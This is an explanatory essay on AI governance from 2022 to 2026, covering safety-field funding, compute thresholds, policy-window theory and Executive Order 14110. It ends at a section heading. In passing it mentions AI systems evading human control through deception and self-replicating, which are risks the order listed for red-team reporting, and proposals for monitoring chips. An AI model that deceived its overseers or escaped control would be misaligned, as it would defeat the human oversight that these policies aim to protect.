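# AI governance from the 2023 opening to the later policy reversals, and how strategists revised their priorities

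## Who the strategists are and what happened from 2022 to 2026

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of creating them. Until late 2022 few governments paid much attention to the risk that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or the loss of human control over very capable systems. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several governments took up that concern within about a year. They set up testing institutes and met at an international summit, and the US president issued an executive order. From late 2024 politicians vetoed, revoked, renamed or postponed many of these measures. In 2026 the US government began to intervene again, this time in the release of individual models.

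An AI risk strategist is anyone who decides, or argues about, where effort to prevent AI catastrophes should go. Strategists include safety researchers choosing projects, foundation officers, think-tank analysts, campaigners, and policy staff at AI companies. Most choose between technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and policy work, which tries to change the rules under which companies build those systems. The two compete for the same people, since a researcher who spends a year briefing legislators can't spend that year running experiments.

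### People and money

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so by these estimates the non-technical share rose from a quarter to about 45 percent in three years. The counts are rough, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, each organisation's publications and what the post calls intuitive guesses. The 2025 list also includes organisations missing from the 2022 list, so better counting explains some of the growth, and one commenter suspected that the technical total was still 50 to 100 percent too low. The direction of the shift is probably right, though, since the number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in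 the same period.

Funding has grown faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Expected giving for 2026 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders, adds up to roughly $1.8 billion, compared with about $550 million the year before, though some of the money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

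Even with sums like these, strategists have to choose, partly because staff are scarcer than dollars. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI staff in May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The post is an advertisement, and a commenter replied with the names of five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million without much study by funders. But the shortage matters most for a kind of grant that policy work often needs, where the funder has to find a gap and recruit someone to found an organisation to fill it. US tax law also limits how much lobbying a charity may do.

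The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, changed its priorities substantially. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive explained that in 2023 the institute had adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and research, with research likely to rank below the other two. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had noticed that policymakers were discussing extinction risk more, and better, since ChatGPT's release. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority". One reader of the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

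That reader and MIRI disagreed about facts. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* calls such facts "strategic parameters" and sorts them into technical ones (how hard alignment is, how soon advanced AI arrives), deployment ones (who will build it) and governance ones (when and why an intervention can work). MIRI's pessimism about alignment is a technical judgement, and it would be a reason to favour policy work even if policy looked quite unpromising. One donor's *Where I Am Donating in 2024* follows much the same reasoning.

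Another argument for policy work is based on company incentives. Companies already pay for some safety research because it protects their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, outsiders who do similar research therefore change little, while advocacy and more ambitious research can change how much safety companies find worth paying for. This holds only to the extent that outside research resembles what companies would have done anyway, which nobody has measured well. Company safety teams are small in any case. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

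### What tractability means

Many strategists compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. As EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts, Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at the project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. That version splits the value of one more worker (or dollar) into three ratios whose units cancel:

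$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\ \text{of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\ \text{of problem solved}}{\%\ \text{increase in resources}} \times \frac{\%\ \text{increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The ratios on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The headcounts above illustrate the last. One recruit raises a field's resources by 1 percent if it has 100 people, but by only 0.2 percent if it has 500. So even if the importance and tractability of AI policy had not changed between 2022 and 2025, an added policy worker in 2025 would have achieved a fifth as much as one in 2022. If a strategist notices that new hires accomplish less than they used to, the cause may be crowding rather than politics.

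Governance tractability here means how much a strategist can expect an added unit of policy effort to reduce catastrophic risk. This is broader than tractability in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, because it also accounts for how crowded the field is. Importance makes little difference when a strategist compares policy with alignment research, since both aim to prevent the same catastrophe.

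"Expect" has its probabilistic meaning here. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a certainty of solving a tenth of it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bill would cut the risk by 2 percent if it stayed in force, but it has a 10 percent chance of passing and, if passed, a 50 percent chance of being repealed by the next government before it matters. The expected reduction is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1 percent. A veto is evidence about the chance of passing and a repeal is evidence about the chance of survival, but neither is evidence of whether the law would have made AI safer, so it is a mistake to lower all three factors together after a bad year.

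The scheme suits policy less well than it suits problems like vaccination. 80,000 Hours warns that tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast, and that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Passing a disclosure law in one state, for example, will look more tractable than governing frontier AI. The formula also has no term for opponents, and the lowest score in its table is just above zero. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that a failed California safety bill left behind "a galvanized opposition" that would organise faster the next time. If that is right, badly timed effort can have negative value.

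### Frontier models, compute thresholds and safety institutes

Most of the disputed measures apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The research organisation Epoch AI defines them in a way that is easier to check, as models that ranked among the top ten in training computation when they came out.

Legislators have often relied on computation as well, because they need to say which models a rule covers before anyone has tested them. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens training computation to the distance a car travels; FLOPS would then be the car's speed. A cluster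 of chips running at 10^20 FLOPS would take about eleven and a half days (a million seconds) to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for general models in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over a day. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so training takes longer.

Compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance and regulators can verify it afterwards. Reaching the threshold costs millions of dollars, so small firms and university groups stay outside the rule. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Research that the article cites found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes about 6 × 10^24 three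 years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. An old threshold can therefore miss dangerous new models and catch many that are nowhere near the frontier.

There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and pairing it with a way to update it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, without taking the whole law back through Parliament.

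The closer scrutiny often falls to a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways to evaluate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The American one was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### Orders, rules, statutes and promises

Governments and companies acted through four legal forms, which differ in how quick they are to create and how easy they are for others to undo.

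An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. It can place duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president or an agency that power.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that a body such as the Commerce Department writes under authority from Congress. The agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give its reasons, which can take a year or more. An administration that wants to repeal a finished rule usually has to repeat these steps.

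A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and repealing it takes another vote. But courts can strike a statute down, and federal law can displace state law (preemption). The EU's AI Act is a regulation, but it is in practice a statute because it applies directly in every member state and weakening its main provisions takes new legislation.

Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies. A company can make one quickly and usually faces no more than some embarrassment for breaking it.

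A measure's form is only a rough guide to its durability, meaning whether it keeps its function after the people who made it lose power. An office can remain in place after the order that led to its creation ends, and a statute can go unenforced.

### Timeline, November 2022 to July 2026

The entries for June and July 2026 are based on Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

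| Stage | Date | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| | 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| | 30 May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| | 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| | 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
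| | 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| | December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act |
| | February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces the safety bill SB 1047 in California |
| First setbacks | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| | 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| | 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
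| | 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election |
| Reversals | 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| | 23 January 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American AI leadership |
| | 10–11 February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration |
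| | 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its safety institute the AI Security Institute |
| | June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| | 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws |
| | 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI models |
| | 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
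| | 19 November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying parts of the AI Act |
| | 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws |
| Return of US federal intervention | April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws |
| | June 2026 | An executive order calls for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models |
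| | 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models |
| | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic's two models become available again |

Some events don't match the stage they fall in. The EU adopted its AI law in the year of the first setbacks, and California passed an AI safety law in the year of reversals.

Strategists were already arguing about the record before the later stages happened. In December 2024, Leicht described the period after ChatGPT as a policy window, a limited time when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Leicht thought that whether advocates had moved too early depended on their aims. Those who expected only one chance at binding rules should, if anything, have pushed harder, while those who expected further windows should have spent the first one building institutions and avoided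 fights they were likely to lose. The same veto or revocation can therefore support opposite advice, depending on what a strategist believes about the next window.

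## Policy windows and the opening of 2023

Strategists who call 2023 a policy window are borrowing a term from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book tried to explain why governments suddenly take up problems they have ignored for years. Kingdon treated public attention as only one of several conditions for policy change. AI risk gained attention very fast in the spring of 2023, while the other conditions mostly lagged.

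### Kingdon's three streams

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes Kingdon's view of policymaking, in which problems, solutions and politics run as three separate streams, at different speeds, and can arrive in any order. Kingdon thought it was wrong to picture policymaking as a sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants draw up options and a minister picks one.

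The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. A worsening statistic, a sudden event or bad results from an existing programme can make officials notice one of them. How much attention a problem gets depends only loosely on how serious it is. Attention also fades quickly, so even a major event may have little lasting effect unless it confirms an existing worry.

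The policy stream consists of proposals, which circulate for years among researchers, legislative staff and interest groups, who amend them until enough people accept them. Kingdon called this "softening". A proposal that survives is technically feasible, fits the values of the specialists, has a tolerable cost, and has some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. For example, the British government had the same motive for privatising telecoms as rail, but telecoms was technically easier to privatise. Because softening takes much longer than attention lasts, advocates usually need a finished proposal before the problem becomes urgent.

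The politics stream determines whether anyone in power has the motive and the opportunity to act. *Travelling Far and Wide?*, a study that applies the theory to autocracies, lists the stream's main parts as governments, parliaments, parties, interest groups and the "national mood". A change of government often affects this stream more than persuasion does.

A policy window opens when the three streams come together, but someone still has to join them. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, money and reputation on a favoured proposal and wait for a problem they can attach it to. According to the Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, a window can close because the problem seems fixed, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out. Cairney and Zahariadis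 say that most windows close before anyone uses them.

The theory's terms are easy to use loosely, which is a weakness when applying it to AI. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found that only 334 of the 3,459 articles citing Kingdon's framework from 2014 to 2022 really applied it, and they repeat an older complaint that scholars share its vocabulary without sharing its definitions. If a window is called open or closed simply because something did or didn't pass, the word explains nothing. Avoiding this requires judging each stream separately, on evidence from the time. Kingdon was also mainly explaining how an issue gets onto the agenda, which is far short of producing a law that works.

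### Structural windows and media attention

Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, wrote *The Closing Window* as a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper uses the same metaphor, but for whether governments could still restrain AI if they became convinced it was too dangerous. This window is structural, since it depends on where the chips are and how much computation a dangerous model needs.

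The regime Barnett has in mind would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rival states check one another's compliance. It would work only as long as dangerous models need large clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low figure is slightly faster than the nine-month doubling that makes fixed compute thresholds go out of date. At the high figure, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 5 × 10^20 in three years, which is under two months' work for one processor running at 10^14 FLOPS, roughly the rated speed of a good gaming card. The range is far too wide to predict when the window will close, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are.

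Containing a dangerous model that already exists is harder still. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how reversible each one is. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. Six are difficult to reverse, and four are reversible. Three of those four are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and weak enforcement. So a political window that has shut can reopen after an election or an accident, but a structural one mostly can't. A strategist who accepts this has a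 reason to use any political opening to track chips and build monitoring tools before working on, for example, disclosure rules. This advice depends on wanting the option of a halt, though, and Barnett grants that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that would settle for liability law or company reporting.

Media attention is easy to mistake for a policy window because the two often occur together. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites research on English-language news in which coverage of generative AI spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Such a spike can influence the problem stream, but it doesn't give legislators a bill to vote for or a reason to spend political capital on it.

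### March to May 2023

Four public events within ten weeks put catastrophic AI risk in front of politicians.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, but no major lab paused. It clearly moved the problem stream. It also moved the policy stream a little by listing what governments should create: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. But these proposals were too general for a legislature to vote on. The politics stream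 hardly moved, because the letter addressed its main demand to companies.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he said had acted "very responsibly". He had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His only proposal was that scientists should not scale AI up further until they know whether they can control it. His departure mattered to the problem stream because it was hard to accuse a researcher of his standing, who had just given up his job at a company selling AI, of exaggerating the technology's power to sell it.

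On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, records the clearest movement in the policy stream that spring. Altman suggested requiring licences and tests for models above a capability threshold. Republican senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry. Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not remember large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

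The senators and the strategists had different problems in mind, even though the hearing looked like three streams meeting. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Other senators asked about election manipulation, voice cloning, songwriters' copyright, local news and whether people could sue. Nearly all of them drew on the example of social media, which they felt Congress had failed to regulate. The hearing established AI as a problem for the Senate to address, but did not do the same for catastrophic risk.

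The last of the four events addressed that gap directly. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, did not, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted. More than 350 scientists, researchers and executives could agree on the sentence partly because it proposed no policies. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023),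 gave the aim as opening up discussion. The statement achieved that aim but did not advance the policy stream.

By June the problem stream was strong, though politicians and strategists understood the problem differently. The policy stream held one bold idea, licensing, which had gone through almost none of what Kingdon calls softening up. The politics stream was favorable in Washington, but senators could be friendly at a hearing without committing to anything. None of them faced voters who demanded a licensing law, and Congress never passed one. The main American response was President Biden's October executive order, which needed no vote. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so the EU already had a draft law well into negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, which fits Kingdon's point about preparing solutions early.

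### Who urged speed and who urged caution

The people who wanted fast action on AI disagreed about what to do. The Future of Life Institute wanted to start with a pause and build new institutions alongside it. On 12 April, three weeks after its letter, it published policy recommendations that a legislator's aide might use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought a pause was too weak and argued in March for shutting AI development down. Altman wanted the United States to act first and then help set international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Marcus asked for a cabinet-level department, access for independent scientists to models before wide release, and perhaps an international, neutral laboratory for AI safety modelled on the physics centre CERN.

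Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, took the cautious position among the witnesses. She argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, with no regulation of the technology itself. She thought existing regulators could do much of this and that creating a new agency might delay action on present risks. Senator Chris Coons answered that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need. Montgomery agreed, which weakened her case somewhat. Rules for uses don't address a model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to use, so she and Altman disagreed about what the law should regulate as well as how quickly.

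Some critics objected to the agenda more than to the speed. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the DAIR Institute's reply to the pause letter. The institute, a research group whose members include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wanted governments to deal with concrete harms such as job losses, disinformation and biased systems. An editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar argument in June. These critics also wanted AI policy, so they were competing for the same policy window with advocates focused on catastrophic risks.

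Several people and organisations changed what they worked on. MIRI made the largest change, turning to policy and communication. Marcus told the senators that he had moved towards policy "in recent months" because he was concerned about the risks. The non-technical workforce grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, which suggests that many others followed. Many of them arrived after the spring of 2023, by which time the first encounters with politicians had taken place.

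### Why the first encounters went well

Advocates achieved a surprising amount in 2023 if the policy and politics streams were weak. Leicht offers an explanation in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit of February 2025. In 2023 politicians were willing to admit that they did not understand AI. They urgently wanted someone to explain it, and few people were qualified to do so. Many of those who could explain it well were worried about catastrophe, so their briefings included warnings and policy ideas along with the facts. There was no party line yet, so advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in the big technology companies. Leicht calls this "political framing on a blank piece of paper".

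Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Sunak met repeatedly with prominent safety advocates, and his government later founded the first safety institute and hosted the Bletchley summit.

The Senate transcript supports part of this. It shows two senators who were unusually open to being told what to do. Republican John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence, and then asked each for two or three specific rules. "This is your shot, man," he told Marcus. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said his own questions were an attempt to understand what the models could do.

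The senators were already strongly inclined to think of AI in terms of social media, and this shaped what they heard. Even with an expert in the room, Blumenthal took a sentence about human extinction to be about employment. Leicht's mechanism probably needs repeated private contact of the kind Sunak had, and an hour or two of seven-minute question rounds is a poor substitute.

Sunak's position also made him unusually easy to work with. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that in Britain a single party can dominate Parliament, and a prime minister can in any case set up an institute or invite foreign leaders to a conference without a new statute. For measures like these, the politics stream depended almost entirely on Sunak's opinion, whereas an advocate who persuades a US senator gains only one vote in a hundred. The British case is good evidence that early briefings can move a head of government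 to do things within his own power, but it offers little evidence about whether they could have produced legislation. Leicht also doesn't compare Sunak with leaders who had similar briefings and did nothing, so it is hard to separate the effect of the briefings from that of Sunak's own interest in technology.

Whatever its size, the advantage was temporary because it depended on making a first impression. A strategist who joined the effort in 2024 because the 2023 briefings had gone well was relying on conditions that were already disappearing.

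Evidence from Sweden can test the claim that experts led and politicians followed. Bruinsma and colleagues searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned artificial intelligence. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles among themselves and noted whether each one's core argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete, current problem), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk.

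Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from NGOs 10. The other four had authors from both companies and universities. This was a change for Sweden, where the public had tended to follow the parties on earlier questions about computers and robots. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most of the politicians' pieces did not argue about risk at all. So far this matches Leicht's account of experts filling a space that politicians had left open.

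It matches less well on what the experts said. Of the academics' pieces, 14 concerned short-term risks and 8 long-term ones. None of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. The long-term pieces came mainly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Experts in Sweden therefore mostly led the debate away from the concerns of AI risk strategists. Experts got a hearing because their knowledge was scarce, but which experts a politician met first was partly luck.

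The study is small and covers one country, and its authors call the findings preliminary. The coders split the articles between them, and the paper reports no test of how far they agreed, so another team might well separate short-term from long-term risk differently. The figures by type of author are also slightly inconsistent, since politicians are credited with 14 articles but only 12 of these are in a risk category. Opinion pages show who wants to argue in public and whom editors will print, which is weak evidence of who influences ministers.

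### The argument for moving at once

The premises behind the case for shifting people into policy immediately are spread across the letter, the statement and the testimony, and no single text from 2023 contains the whole case. People disputed each premise at the time.

The case starts from the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe soon enough that governments need to act now. Hinton's shortened forecast and the extinction statement were its main support. Marcus favoured regulation but told the Senate that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and mentioned 50 years as a possible figure. DAIR's researchers thought that talk of extinction drew effort away from people whom AI was already harming. The objection about timing looks weak now, given what AI systems can do in 2026. Faster progress doesn't settle DAIR's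 objection, which is about priorities.

The case for regulation also rested on the premise that companies would not restrain themselves. The pause letter described labs "locked in an out-of-control race", and Marcus said the big companies' plan amounted to asking for trust. Altman replied that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, and Montgomery pointed to IBM's internal ethics board. Neither reply does much to rebut the premise. A company can test one model carefully and still have to release the next one early because a competitor has, and Altman himself was asking for outside rules.

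Supporters also had to believe that governments could do something useful. This looks like the weakest premise, and legislators themselves doubted it. Durbin doubted that Congress could respond to fast-moving technology quickly and with enough expertise, saying "we're not designed for that". Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that ignorance would not stop Congress from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and damaging the technology. Durbin also noted that an American agency would have no authority over developers abroad, and Graham said that any international body would fail unless it dealt with China. Altman answered that the chip supply chain gave the United States leverage over other countries, which was plausible, but nobody had drafted a policy for using it.

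People who wanted to act quickly believed the chance would pass. Blumenthal, Coons and Marcus all cited social media, where Congress had waited and harmful practices had become entrenched. Durbin, by contrast, reminded his colleagues that the Senate exists to slow things down and to avoid reacting to public sentiment. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a half-finished proposal has a 10 percent chance of passing now, and a well-prepared one would have a 30 percent chance in the next window. If an advocate can make only one serious attempt, waiting is better whenever the chance that another window opens in time is above one in three. Barnett's structural window sets the deadline, because a second political opening is worth much less if dangerous models can by then run on hardware that nobody tracks. In 2023 nobody had good estimates for any of these quantities, so people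 who agreed about the danger could reasonably disagree about how quickly to act.

The last premise is that an extra person would do more good in policy than in technical alignment research. MIRI accepted it because it was pessimistic about alignment. But even then, it was clear that most of the proposed rules relied on technical knowledge that did not exist. A licence for models above a capability threshold needs a reliable way to measure capabilities. Marcus told Blumenthal that even simple "nutrition labels" for AI would run into the unsolved scientific question of how models generalise to cases unlike their training data. The pause letter called for public funding of technical safety research, and for labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing safety protocols, so a pause without that research would have gained only time. There were three technical workers for every non-technical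 one in 2022, which made a good case for sending the next recruits into policy. The case for moving experienced alignment researchers was much weaker, unless one had already given up, as MIRI had, on their research succeeding in time.

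## Executive Order 14110, from issue to revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months later. The order is therefore a good test case for reversibility, meaning the time and effort a successor needs to undo a measure.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 mattered most for catastrophic risk. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological,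 radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training runs and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real events, and self-replication.

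Until Commerce set other criteria, the order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it sat in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

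The biological threshold covered much smaller developers. Running at full speed, a cluster just large enough to report would perform 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes. A cluster a thousand times smaller would take eleven and a half days, so a laboratory could cross the biological threshold on hardware too small to fall under the cluster reporting requirement.

The order based all these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act when it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies. Those rules would require the companies to report when a foreign person rented computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

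Most of the rest of the order instructed agencies to do things. NIST had 270 days to write safety guidelines, for example, and the Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear or biological threats. Section 4.2 required companies to provide information but not to get permission for anything, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. Senators and Sam Altman had discussed licences in May 2023, but the order did not include them.

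### How much of it agencies carried out

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements in the order and more than 50 federal bodies responsible for them. Of these, 108 had deadlines, and 94 percent of the deadlines fell within a year. The researchers thought the short deadlines might partly reflect the risk that a new president would revoke the order. They published this seventeen days after Biden signed it, so people who followed the subject already knew it could be revoked.

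On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in all, which fits the total of about 101 implied by Stanford's count. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, researchers could confirm only 11 of the 21 tasks that were due within 90 days and that the White House called complete. At 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69. Unconfirmed tasks may still have been done, since agencies differed a lot in how much they published. GAO, Congress's audit office, selected 13 management and hiring requirements, and its report *Artificial Intelligence* found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

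The reporting duty was harder to check. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. The White House marked the task as implemented, but Stanford HAI and two other Stanford groups, which tracked the order line by line, rated it only "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to answer. By October the White House was reporting that companies had told Commerce about their test results, training plans and large computing clusters.

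In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have replaced the one-time survey with regular reporting. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, and any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

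The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, so it could have covered training spread over several buildings. It left biological models to a separate survey. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce did not finish the rule in the 101 days left before the inauguration. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not finalised.

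Probably no model in use had crossed the threshold by then. BIS wrote in the proposal that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey that Epoch AI had published in April 2024. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The reports could still be useful, because they covered plans as well as finished models. But if Epoch AI's later projection of ten notable models above the threshold by 2026 is about right, the duty would have covered more than a few released models only after Trump had revoked the order.

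### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

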